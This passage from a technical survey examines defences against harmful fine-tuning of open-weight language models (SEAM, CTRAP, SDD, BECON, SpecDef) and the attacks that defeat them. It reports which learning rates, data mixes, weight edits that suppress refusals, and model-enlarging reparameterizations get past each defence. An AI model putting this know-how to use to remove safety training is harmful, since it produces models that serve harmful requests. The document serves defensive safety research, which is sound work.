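The bound shrinks with ε, but an ε that is too small gives a bad estimate, because computers store numbers with limited precision and dividing by ε magnifies any rounding error. In the two-weight network from the first section, the true column of the Hessian was (4, 4). Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. A shift of 0.01 changes the gradient from (4.00, 2.00) to (4.04, 2.04), which gives the right answer. A shift of 0.001 changes it to (4.004, 2.004), which the computer rounds to (4.00, 2.00), so the estimate is zero.

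Wang and colleagues chose an ε of 10⁻³ after testing several values with the cosine term alone. Values of 10⁻⁶, and of 10⁻² or above, either damaged the model before any attack or produced a weaker collapse.

The theorem is about the accuracy of the defender's gradient. It does not bound how harmful the model can become under attack, or show that the model will collapse before it becomes harmful. The evidence on both questions comes from experiments.

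### Results on Llama-2-7B

The main experiments used the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The developer trained it for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset and 4,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The attacker then trained all the weights for 250 steps on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples.

In the table below, harmfulness is the average score that a classifier gives to the model's answers to harmful requests. Ability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, where random guessing scores roughly 25%. The results after attack are averages over 20 runs, and all values except the learning rates are percentages.

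| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At low learning rates, the SEAM model lost some ability but still refused in fluent English. At the two highest rates it produced strings of disconnected words, which explains why its harmfulness was close to zero. GPT-4o, acting as a second judge, rated at most 2% of the model's answers as harmful at any of these learning rates.

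Without the cosine term in the objective, attacks left general ability largely intact, so this term causes the collapse. Its weight, β, also matters. When β was reduced from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ produced a model with 67.5% harmfulness and 47.3% ability. Without the refusal term, the model was close to random guessing even before an attack.

SEAM also left the model trainable on harmless tasks. After fine-tuning, it scored 17.3% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 18.8% for the undefended model, and the two were nearly equal on two text-classification tasks. Fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous did not trigger the collapse either. Wang and colleagues found that the model's ability rose slightly, to 52.4%.

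### Attacks between refusal and collapse

Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model with 50 times the computation of the original attack, but its ability rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. This difficulty of repair gives open weights limited protection, because the attacker still has the original download and can start again with different settings. The defence's value depends more on whether any setting produces a model that is harmful and still capable.

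Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main set met both conditions, but three of their other results did:

- On Llama-3.1-8B, one attack left a harmfulness of 12.6% and an ability of 35.5%.
- On Llama-3.2-3B, another left 17.5% and 40.4%.
- On Llama-2-7B, when the attacker used categories of harm that the developer had not trained on, the weakest attack left 11.7% and 49.7%.

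These are still large improvements over the undefended models, which reached a harmfulness of 78.0%, 77.4% and 27.1% under the same attacks. The defence also reduced ability more on some models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered ability from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

Mixing harmful and ordinary data avoided the collapse. When 20% of the attacker's examples were harmful, the SEAM model's ability score was 50.8%, almost the same as at release. Its harmfulness was only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, so SEAM resisted this attack without self-destructing. Harmfulness increased with the share of harmful data, and Wang and colleagues did not report shares above 20% in this test.

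Slow training produced a similar borderline result. After 12,500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model scored 9.9% on harmfulness and 39.2% on ability, and after 50,000 steps it had collapsed.

SEAM gives almost no protection against attacks that do not train the model. In Wang and colleagues' test, a direct edit to the weights that suppresses refusals succeeded 98% of the time on the SEAM model and 99% on the undefended one. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found the same weakness in a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B. The edit does not follow the harmful gradient, so the opposed gradients do not affect it. Wang and colleagues reduced the success rate to 36% by further training the model on more varied refusals.

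### CTRAP and SDD

CTRAP (Collapse Trap) brings about collapse by simulating an attack. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, take a single simulated step of harmful training and train the model so that, after this step, it would predict the same word, such as "error", whatever the text before it. With ℓ_H as the harmful loss, the objective is

L_align(θ) + λL_collapse(θ − α∇ℓ_H(θ)).

SEAM only requires harmful training to make the model worse at ordinary tasks, whereas CTRAP requires it to make the model output a fixed word. CTRAP's collapse loss is the average negative log-probability of that word on ordinary conversations.

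After an attack with 500 harmful examples, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers in 11.3% of cases with CTRAP and 65.5% with ordinary safety training. CTRAP's effectiveness depends on the size of the simulated step. In a weaker attack, the share of harmful answers was 2.2% at the chosen step size, but above 10% when the step was ten times smaller or larger.

SDD (Self-Degraded Defense; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model in the ordinary way on harmful requests paired with fluent answers on unrelated subjects. In one pair, the answer to a request for help with cyberbullying is a passage about J.K. Rowling. Harmful fine-tuning has to make these good answers less likely, and Chen and colleagues argue that this damages the model's ability to write good answers in general. SDD needs no simulated attack or comparison of gradients. Its objective contains neither the attacker's updates nor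 the model's activations, so it belongs to neither of the two families.

Chen and colleagues prove that harmful training can lower general accuracy in a simplified model that selects features and passes them to a linear classifier. They show that suitable parameter settings exist, but not that training with SDD reaches them.

Chen and colleagues tested SDD on Llama-2-7B-chat. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 80% of the undefended model's answers received the highest harmfulness rating, compared with none of the SDD model's. Harmful fine-tuning also reduced the SDD model's MMLU accuracy from 47.0% to 29.3%, while harmless fine-tuning raised it to 49.1%. However, the released SDD model answers harmful requests with irrelevant text instead of refusing, so they also made a version that states a refusal first.

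Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP and SDD, but not SEAM, against their longer attacks. The models protected by either defence ended up more harmful than they were at release.

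## Slowing harmful training through curvature: condition-number immunization and BECON

TAR, PATCHER and SEAM try to change where harmful training leads. A weight-space defence can instead try to slow that training by giving the harmful loss a shape on which gradient descent makes little progress. Zheng and colleagues call this model immunization. They describe the shape by the condition number κ of the Hessian, the ratio of its largest singular value σ_max to its smallest, σ_min.

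### The classical bound

Suppose the attacker's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction, like a bowl. Let w* be the lowest point. If the attacker uses gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/σ_max, the weights wₜ after t steps satisfy

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖².

The steepest direction limits the learning rate. In the flattest direction the slope is much gentler, so the same learning rate gives very short steps.

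At κ = 100, the right-hand side shrinks by 1% per step and halves after about 69 steps. At κ = 10,000, it halves after about 6,900 steps. The number of steps needed to halve it grows almost exactly in proportion to κ.

### Immunizing a feature extractor

Zheng and colleagues consider an attacker who trains only a linear classifier on a frozen feature extractor θ. They call θ immunized if it makes κ much larger on the harmful task than training on the raw inputs would, does not increase κ on a useful task, and still lets the model perform well on the useful task.

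With a linear extractor, each task has its own K in the Hessian θᵀKθ. Suppose K is diagonal, with entries (100, 1) for the useful task and (2, 1) for the harmful one. An extractor that multiplies the first input by 0.1 changes these entries to (1, 1) and (0.02, 1). This lowers κ from 100 to 1 on the useful task and raises it from 2 to 50 on the harmful one.

Both tasks share θ, so immunization depends on how their inputs differ. If the two K matrices are proportional, κ is the same for both tasks whatever θ is. Zheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that no extractor can serve both aims if the matrices have the same singular vectors in the same order. The matrices in the example above meet this condition, yet κ moves in the right direction on both tasks.

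To find a suitable θ, the developer adds two penalties to the loss on the useful task. For a matrix of full rank with singular values from σ₁ (largest) to σₖ (smallest), and with m as the average of their squares, the penalties are

R_well = ½(σ₁² − m) and R_ill = 2/(m − σₖ²).

The developer minimises R_well on the useful task's Hessian, which favours a small κ, and R_ill on the harmful task's Hessian, which favours a large κ. For example, if the singular values change from (3, 1) to (5, 1), R_well rises from 2 to 6 and R_ill falls from 0.5 to about 0.17.

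Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough gradient step on R_ill alone raises κ if only one singular value equals the minimum. They prove a matching result for R_well. Neither theorem covers the actual training, which uses both penalties and the useful loss at once.

### Results on linear models and vision networks

The experiments used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. With house-sale records, the useful task was predicting plot size and the "harmful" one was predicting sale price. With handwritten digits, each task was recognising one digit. For two larger vision networks, ResNet18 and ViT, the useful task was general image recognition on ImageNet, and the "harmful" ones were identifying car models or countries.

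The table shows how many times larger or smaller κ became, compared with raw inputs for the linear models and with the original network for the others.

| Model and "harmful" task | κ, harmful task | κ, useful task | Useful accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | – |
| Linear, digits | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | – |
| ResNet18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2, 62.4 |
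| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2, 65.0 |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8, 82.8 |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8, 83.2 |

The method worked for all 90 pairings of digits, whereas gradient descent on κ itself failed for 32. Zheng and colleagues also confirmed that training on the harmful task slowed in the house-price and car tests.

These increases would not stop a determined attacker. Raising κ by a factor of 2.4 raises the number of steps in the classical bound by about the same factor, and even a 21-fold increase is manageable when the attacker is only training a classifier. In the linear case, the attacker can skip gradient descent and solve for the best classifier directly with linear algebra. Someone who downloads open weights can also train the feature extractor, which is frozen in the analysis.

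### Why a large condition number is not enough

The classical result is an upper bound on the remaining distance to the optimum, so it limits how slow an attack can be. A large condition number κ loosens that bound but does not prove that the attack is slow.

The loss L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²) has κ = 100 and its minimum at (0, 0). If the attacker starts at (1, 0) with learning rate 1/σ_max = 0.01, all the error lies along the steep direction. The gradient is (100, 0), so one step lands exactly on the minimum. Raising the steep curvature from 100 to 10,000, and lowering the learning rate to match, makes κ a hundred times larger, but the attacker still needs only one step.

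The starting point matters as much as κ. If the attacker starts at (0, 1), all the error lies along the flat direction, so each step multiplies y by 0.99 and the squared distance takes about 35 steps to halve.

The bound also measures distance, while the attacker wants a low loss. One step from (1, 1) leads to (0, 0.99). The squared distance only falls from 2 to 0.98, but the loss falls from 50.5 to 0.49, because almost all of the initial loss came from the steep direction.

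The bound also does not apply to optimisers that adjust each weight's step separately. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) trained two 64 × 64 matrices so that their product would match a target. Before training, they divided one matrix by 100 and multiplied the other by 100, which leaves the product unchanged but raises their lower bound on κ by a factor of 100 million. Plain gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates and stalled at the third. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, converged at all three, though more slowly than without the rescaling.

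### BECON's bounds

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a large κ is necessary for slow convergence but not sufficient, and that the harmful gradient must also be small. Let Δₜ be the gap between the harmful loss after t steps and its lowest possible value, and gₜ the gradient at that point. For κ above 2 and a learning rate η from 1/(κσ_max) up to 2/σ_max, they derive a lower bound on the gap after T steps:

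Δ_T ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵀ Δ₀ − c Σ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(T−1−t)} ‖gₜ‖².

The sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1, and c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²). The published theorem omits the first gradient, which the proof needs. In the example that starts at (1, 0), the loss falls from 50 to 0 in one step, but the published version implies that it would still be at least 48.5.

A lower bound is the right kind of result for a defender because it limits how fast the attacker can progress. This bound is high when κ is large and the gradients are small, but large gradients can push it below zero, where it guarantees nothing.

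A simpler argument makes the role of the gradient clearer. On any convex loss, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at most η‖g‖². Small gradients throughout the attack would therefore keep it slow whatever κ is. Curvature matters less directly:

- The gradient can be small far from the minimum only if some direction is nearly flat, since ½‖g‖² is at least σ_minΔ.
- The attacker can compensate for small gradients with a higher learning rate, but above 2/σ_max plain gradient descent becomes unstable in the steepest direction.

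The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and gradients computed on all the attacker's data at once, and neither assumption holds for a language model. It also depends on the gradients throughout the attack, but the developer can flatten the loss only around the released weights. The attacks in the experiments used AdamW, which rescales its steps, so shrinking all the gradients equally barely shortens the steps. Each step still lowers the loss by less, however.

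### The plateau loss and the curvature proxy

BECON's plateau loss measures how much an attacker gains from one short step. The developer moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and penalises the drop in loss. To first order this drop is ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the harmful loss. If g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1, the weights move by (−0.06, −0.08) and the loss falls by about 0.5. The penalty emphasises the harmful examples whose loss changes most. Booster has a closely related penalty but no curvature term.

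To raise κ, BECON needs an estimate of the Hessian's largest and smallest singular values. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that uses only first derivatives of the network's outputs. For a language model's loss, this matrix equals the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient for one example whose label is sampled from the model's own predictions.

The developer splits a harmful batch of B examples into K sub-batches of M examples each and computes the average gradient gₖ of each one. With these gradients as the columns of a matrix G, the estimate of the Gauss-Newton matrix is

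Ĥ = (M²/B) GGᵀ.

The largest singular value of Ĥ is at least (M²/B) times the largest ‖gₖ‖², and its smallest non-zero singular value is at most (M²/B) times the smallest ‖gₖ‖². BECON therefore raises the largest of these squared lengths and lowers the smallest:

L_align + λ₁L_plateau + λ₂ minₖ‖gₖ‖² − λ₃ maxₖ‖gₖ‖².

L_align is the loss on refusals. The gradient of ‖gₖ‖² is 2Hgₖ, where H is the Hessian of that sub-batch's loss, and BECON estimates this product from the difference between two gradients.

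### Whether the proxy bounds the Hessian

The inequalities hold for Ĥ, but they do not carry over to the true Hessian. In the main experiments, each batch of 16 examples gives four sub-batches, so Ĥ has at most four non-zero singular values. The smallest of these gives little information about the true Hessian's curvature in the flattest of millions of directions.

The bound on the largest singular value can also be far too high, even though Ĥ is correct on average. Suppose 100 directions each have a curvature of 1. For a single example with a sampled label, the squared length of the gradient averages 100, the sum of the curvatures. The estimate of the largest curvature would then be around 100, when the true value is 1.

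Two further approximations separate the proxy from the Hessian. First, the Gauss-Newton matrix omits a term proportional to the model's prediction error, which is large when a safe model is evaluated on harmful answers. Second, BECON uses the actual harmful answers as labels instead of sampled ones, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this generally gives a biased estimate even of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The second approximation makes little practical difference, since using sampled labels changed the rate of harmful answers by at most 1.7 percentage points.

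Nguyen and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the proxy moves curvature in the intended direction. They measured the Hessian for one small group of weights in Qwen3-0.6B during BECON training and found that its largest singular value rose and its smallest fell. They did not make this measurement on the larger models they attacked.

Sakamoto and colleagues object more generally that using gradient descent to look for weights from which gradient descent works badly is self-defeating. They tested this on a two-layer network trained to recognise digits, trying to increase either the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries or the distance from the original weights while keeping the network's outputs unchanged. Across 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, no run greatly increased either quantity without changing the outputs. Yet one can construct weights that greatly increase these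 quantities and preserve the outputs by rescaling the layers, and SpecDef changes weight matrices in a similar way. The experiment is also small, and it requires the network to preserve all its outputs, which BECON does not.

### Separating curvature from flatness

Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of BECON on Llama-2-7B in a simulated fine-tuning service. The user submits 1,000 examples, of which 20% are harmful and the rest are for one of three ordinary tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles or solving school mathematics problems). The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a classifier flags as harmful after fine-tuning.

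| Training before fine-tuning | Reviews | News | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Method of Zheng and colleagues, adapted | 38.6 | 38.0 | 27.8 |
| BECON, curvature terms only | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| BECON, plateau loss only | 13.1 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Full BECON | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

On mathematics, the two parts together did much better than either alone. (A second report of the plateau-only result gives 10.4%, which does not change the ranking.) On reviews and news, the curvature terms alone did almost as well as the full method. On Qwen3-4B, the curvature terms alone did better than the full method on mathematics (3.1% against 4.8%).

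These results show that the curvature terms help, but they don't show that raising κ is the reason. One term lowers the gradient of a harmful sub-batch, which also flattens the loss. The adapted version of the earlier method gave no protection, but Nguyen and colleagues had to extend it well beyond the linear setting that its proofs cover.

### Attacks on released weights

For the open-weight tests, the attacker trained Llama-2-7B on harmful examples only and chose the learning rate and the number of epochs, or passes over the data. The attacker used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers as training continued. RepNoise is short for representation noising.

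| Epochs | BECON | Booster | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 13.0 | 42.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 16.3 | 50.6 |
| 20 | 27.5 | 24.3 | 15.7 | 54.5 |
| 50 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 43.4 | 55.1 |
| 75 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.8 | 54.9 |

BECON slowed the attack considerably but did not prevent it. After 5 epochs it resisted the attack far better than RepNoise and TAR, but after 100 epochs all three gave harmful answers to between 52% and 56% of requests. Booster beat BECON at every training length tested except 5 epochs, by at most 3.2 percentage points. Since Booster has no curvature term, this sweep gives little reason to think BECON's curvature terms add much protection to open weights.

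Most of these figures come from a single run. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-epoch attack with two more random seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4% and 36.9%, far above the 15.7% in the table, while BECON stayed close to 25%. As in the PATCHER comparison, TAR's poor results may partly reflect its tamper-resistance weight. The weight here was 2, far above the 0.1 that TAR's designers used for refusals.

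Attackers can also save time by raising the learning rate. In the 5-epoch attack, BECON's score rose from 1.0% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ to 34.3% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 54.8% at 5 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rates should have failed if sharp curvature had made large steps unstable, as it would for plain gradient descent.

BECON held up better in two milder tests. When the attacker trained all the weights on 100 harmful examples for up to 5 epochs at learning rates of at most 10⁻⁵, the score stayed below 6%. Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON's penalties to an unlearning method called NPO and tested the model on WMDP's biology questions. Three epochs of relearning raised accuracy from 26% to 51% with NPO alone, but left it at about 26% with the penalties added. When the attacker used 60 examples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with the penalties added.

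The released model lost some general ability. Its accuracy barely changed on MMLU, but fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on school science questions and from 59.0% to 55.3% on a test of common-sense sentence completion. The model could still be trained on harmless tasks, although its accuracy after training on mathematics was 16.0%, compared with 18.2% for the undefended model. BECON took about twice as long to train as TAR or RepNoise.

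## Rescaling weight matrices: SpecDef and the proof of its limits

BECON raises curvature by training, so its penalties trade off against the model's usefulness. SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, avoids this trade-off by enlarging chosen weight matrices and cancelling the effect on the outputs. Rosati and colleagues call such a change a spectral reparameterization because it alters the Hessian's singular values (its spectrum) but not the function the model computes.

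### The idea in two weights

The network from the first section multiplies its input x by w and then by u. If x = 1 and the correct output is 1, the loss is ½(uw − 1)², which has a minimum at u = w = 1. The largest singular value of the Hessian at a minimum is u² + w², which equals 2 when u = w = 1. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by this value, so the largest stable rate is 1.

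Multiplying w by 100 and dividing u by 100 leaves the product uw at 1, so the network gives the same output for every input. However, u² + w² rises to about 10,000, and the largest stable learning rate falls to about 0.0002.

This does not always slow training. Suppose an attacker wants the output to be 2. The slope for u is now −100, so one step at a learning rate of 0.0001 raises u from 0.01 to 0.02, and the output becomes 2. The steeper surface requires a smaller learning rate but also produces larger gradients, and here the two effects cancel.

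The attack slows down if it also has to change weights that the defender did not rescale. Suppose a third weight v handles a different kind of input and contributes ½(v − 1)² to the loss, so its curvature is 1. Before the rescaling, the attacker could train at a rate of 0.5 and halve the error in v in one step. Afterwards, at a rate of 0.0001, halving it takes about 6,900 steps. The slowdown therefore comes from the difference in curvature between the steep and flat directions, which the condition number measures.

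### From a weight matrix to the Hessian

The main theorem extends this idea to larger networks. It considers one block of the Hessian, containing the second derivatives for one pair of layers, and assumes that this block is a product ABC. B is a weight matrix, while A and C depend on the input and the rest of the network. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix and σᵣ the r-th largest, then for any r₁ and r₂

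σ₁(H) ≥ σ_{r₁}(A) σ₁(B) σ_{r₂}(C) cos θ₁ cos θ₂.

The two cosines measure how well the matrices line up. The first is between the main output direction of BC and the r₁ directions that A stretches most. The second is between the direction that B stretches most and the r₂ main output directions of C. If either pair is at right angles, its cosine is zero and the bound gives no information. A larger r₁ or r₂ includes more directions and can raise the cosine, but it also makes the bound use a smaller singular value.

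Rosati and colleagues tested the bound using networks only four units wide. When the chosen matrix in a three-layer network had a largest singular value of 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true value for the Hessian averaged 580.

These figures, like the proof, concern the second derivatives of the network's output. The Hessian of the loss combines those derivatives with the Gauss-Newton matrix from the previous section. The theorem carries over to the loss if the Gauss-Newton part is comparatively small. Rosati and colleagues expect this while the model still fits the attacker's data badly. In the two-weight example, by contrast, all the curvature at the minimum comes from the Gauss-Newton part, so rescaling can also raise curvature where the theorem does not apply.

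### The SpecDef procedure

The developer chooses some layers, a number k of singular values and a multiplier α. For each chosen weight matrix θ, the procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition θ = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values.
2. Multiply the k largest singular values by α to get Σ′, and replace θ with θ′ = UΣ′Vᵀ.
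3. Insert a new linear layer, UΣΣ′⁻¹Uᵀ, directly after θ′.

Multiplying the new layer by θ′ gives back θ. For example, if θ is diagonal with entries (3, 1), k = 1 and α = 100, then θ′ has entries (300, 1) and the new layer has entries (0.01, 1). The new layer is necessary because most language models apply a nonlinear function between their existing layers, which usually prevents the next existing layer from undoing the rescaling.

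SpecDef needs no training because the developer already knows which change cancels the rescaling. It uses no data, loss or gradients, so it does not need examples of harmful text. Rosati and colleagues applied it to ten layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in under 15 seconds. In most of their language-model tests, they changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Changing every layer can double the size of the model.

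The published proof that SpecDef raises curvature uses the wrong block of the Hessian. The two layers that define this block have both θ′ and the new layer between them, and the product of θ′ and the new layer is the original θ, so the block does not change. Pairing the new layer with an earlier one recovers the conclusion. For example, take a chain of four weights with output dcbax, where every weight and x are 1. SpecDef raises b (θ′) to 100 and lowers c (the new layer) to 0.01. The second derivative with respect to a and d is cb, which stays at 1, but the one with respect to a and c is db, which rises to 100. The numerical checks on small networks did use the new layer and an earlier one.

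### What "provably slow" means

Rosati and colleagues describe SpecDef as provably slowing training. They rely on two standard results about how many steps an attacker needs. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to a point where the gradient is zero, and let L be an upper limit on the curvature, which must be at least σ₁(H). For gradient descent, the paper gives the number of steps needed to bring the gradient down to size ε as

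k ≥ (LD/ε)².

The formula (LD/ε)² gives an upper bound on the number of steps needed to bring the gradient down to ε, although it looks like a minimum. After k steps, the smallest gradient so far is at most LD/√k, so (LD/ε)² steps are always enough. In the rescaled two-weight network, where the attacker wants an output of 2, L is about 10,000 and D is about 0.01. For ε = 1 the formula gives 10,000 steps, but the attacker needs only one.

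The second result concerns Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum to gradient descent. On a convex loss, √(2LD²/ε) − 1 steps are again sufficient to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. No method based only on gradients can guarantee a substantially better rate for every convex loss with the same L. This limit comes from the hardest such losses, and nobody has shown that the harmful loss of a SpecDef model is one of them.

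SpecDef raises the curvature of the loss if the alignment terms are not too small, so plain gradient descent needs a lower learning rate to remain stable. No theorem gives a minimum number of steps for a harmful attack. For Newton's method, the relevant quantity is the Hessian's rate of change. Rosati and colleagues call their result for this method "permissive" because larger weights allow this rate to increase but do not guarantee that it will.

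The practical argument for SpecDef also depends on there being a learning rate below which training has no noticeable effect. If SpecDef makes all higher rates unstable, training fails. Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with α at the reciprocal of this limit, so a limit of 10⁻⁶ gives an α of one million. They base the limit on relearning tests in which undefended models did not recover the knowledge within 510 steps at rates below 10⁻⁶. However, a defended model has larger gradients, so it might still learn at a rate that is too low for the original.

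### Results on language models

For the relearning tests, Rosati and colleagues used a version of Llama-3.1-8B treated with the unlearning method ELM. It answered 20.4% of held-out WMDP biology questions correctly. The attacker trained all the weights on other questions from the same set. In a second test, the attacker trained the ordinary Llama model on BeaverTails to make it comply with harmful requests.

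Each run ended early if the model passed 60% on the attacker's measure or if its perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so Rosati and colleagues treated a doubling as the model's collapse and counted it as a success for the defence. The table shows the average number of steps before a run ended, across three runs at the lowest learning rate tested, 10⁻⁶.

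| Multiplier α | Relearning: steps | Relearning: collapsed | Harmful fine-tuning: steps | Harmful fine-tuning: collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no SpecDef) | 120 | None | 293 | None |
| 1,000 | 176 | Some | 33 | Some |
| 2,500 | 46 | All | 20 | Some |
| 10,000 | 13 | All | 13 | Some |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | All | 10 | All |

With a multiplier α of one million, every run collapsed almost immediately in both tests, and the same happened at the four higher learning rates. Even when α was one billion, the released model's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one percentage point.

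A multiplier too small to cause collapse can leave the model easier to attack than it was before. At α = 10,000, at least one of the three harmful fine-tuning runs passed 60% harmfulness within about 20 steps without collapsing, whereas the undefended model took 293 steps on average. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this effect, attribute it to the larger gradients, and intend SpecDef only for multipliers high enough to cause collapse.

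GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar threshold. On the undefended model, LoRA attacks at three learning rates passed 60% harmfulness in an average of 193 to 580 steps. With five layers changed, some runs at the two lower learning rates still succeeded at α = 1,000, but all runs collapsed at α = 10,000.

The Llama tests covered the learning rates at which the undefended model could learn. Rates below 10⁻⁶ may be useful to an attacker against SpecDef because the defended model has larger gradients, but the tests did not show whether such an attack could succeed.

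### Results on Stable Diffusion

Tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 give some evidence on this point. The developer started with a version that could no longer imitate Van Gogh's style, and the attacker used LoRA to restore that ability. Rosati and colleagues then measured how much less the defended model's pictures resembled Van Gogh-style reference images than an unprotected model's pictures did after an attack. A higher figure means better protection. The table uses DINO, one of their three measures of visual similarity. All values except the multipliers are percentages.

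| Multiplier α | Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44.1 | 32.9 | −7.5 | −9.0 |
| 100,000 | 44.2 | 40.4 | 33.9 | −2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 50.4 | 38.6 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |

At α = 10,000, the protection disappeared when the learning rate fell to 10⁻⁶, and at α = 100,000 it disappeared at 10⁻⁷. The two-weight example would suggest this pattern, since a larger multiplier lowers the range of useful learning rates. At α = 1 billion, every attack in the table left a model that produced only black images.

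SpecDef's effect also depended on how many layers it changed. In another test, the attacker tried to restore the model's ability to produce nude images. After the attack, about 119 of the unprotected model's roughly 200 test images contained nudity. SpecDef with α = 10,000 reduced this to 103 with one changed layer and 83 with five. With 25 or all 48 of the eligible matrices changed, the number fell to zero.

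### Optimisers that use curvature

An attacker might try to compensate for steep directions with an optimiser that takes curvature into account. Rosati and colleagues repeated the Llama relearning test with three such optimisers. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the Hessian's diagonal and take smaller steps for weights with high curvature. Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix so that the update is roughly the same size in every direction.

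Every Sophia run collapsed at α = 1,000, and AdaHessian failed at 10,000. At α = 1,000, Muon recovered the knowledge in an average of 140 steps at one learning rate, compared with 316 steps on the model without SpecDef. Some Muon runs avoided collapse at α = 10,000, but none did at 100,000.

In the four-weight chain, the large second derivative is taken with respect to two different weights, a and c, so it lies off the diagonal of the Hessian. An estimate of the diagonal alone would miss it. Rosati and colleagues computed the full Hessian of a small network and found that SpecDef had its largest effect off the diagonal.

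They also trained that network to separate points on two intertwined spirals, using six optimisers and retuning their settings after applying SpecDef. Adam's best learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and its accuracy fell from 80.6% to 64.8% (guessing would give about 50%). The accuracy of KFAC, which uses a more detailed approximation of curvature, fell from 83.5% to 61.6%. In this small network, retuning the learning rate did not restore normal training within 1,000 passes over the data.

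### The cost to ordinary users

SpecDef changes the curvature for every task that uses the rescaled layers, so it affects harmless training as well as harmful training. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presented the method as a lock on training for any task. It compared the method to digital rights management, the technology that restricts what buyers can do with films or music.

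Users could still train models defended with TAR, SEAM or BECON on at least some harmless tasks. SpecDef removes this ability, so it suits a model that people are meant to run but not adapt. It also interferes with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Rosati and colleagues tried quantization as an attack and found that it immediately made the defended model numerically unstable. A user who quantized the model for convenience would presumably have the same problem.

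Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions of SpecDef could tie harmful data to particular singular values, so that rescaling those values would slow only some kinds of training.

### Two theorems on the limits

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an informed attacker can overcome this kind of defence. Their first limit theorem concerns which parts of a network a developer can use to raise curvature without limit while preserving its outputs. It makes three main assumptions:

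- The network is feed-forward, meaning that data passes through its layers in order.
- The inputs have bounded length.
- The nonlinear functions between layers do not stretch distances much, and their first and second derivatives are bounded.

Under these assumptions, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the largest singular value of the Hessian without limit. Each block of the Hessian is built from weight matrices, inputs and derivatives of the nonlinear functions. The inputs and derivatives are bounded, so on their own they can raise curvature only up to a fixed level. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to the attention and normalisation layers of modern language models under mild further conditions.

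The second theorem gives the increase in model size that lets an attacker reverse the change. Let M be the largest singular value among the network's weight matrices. For any whole number k, an attacker can reduce M to M^{1/k} without changing the network's outputs by making the model about k times larger. If M is 10⁶, it falls to 1,000 at k = 2 and to 100 at k = 3.

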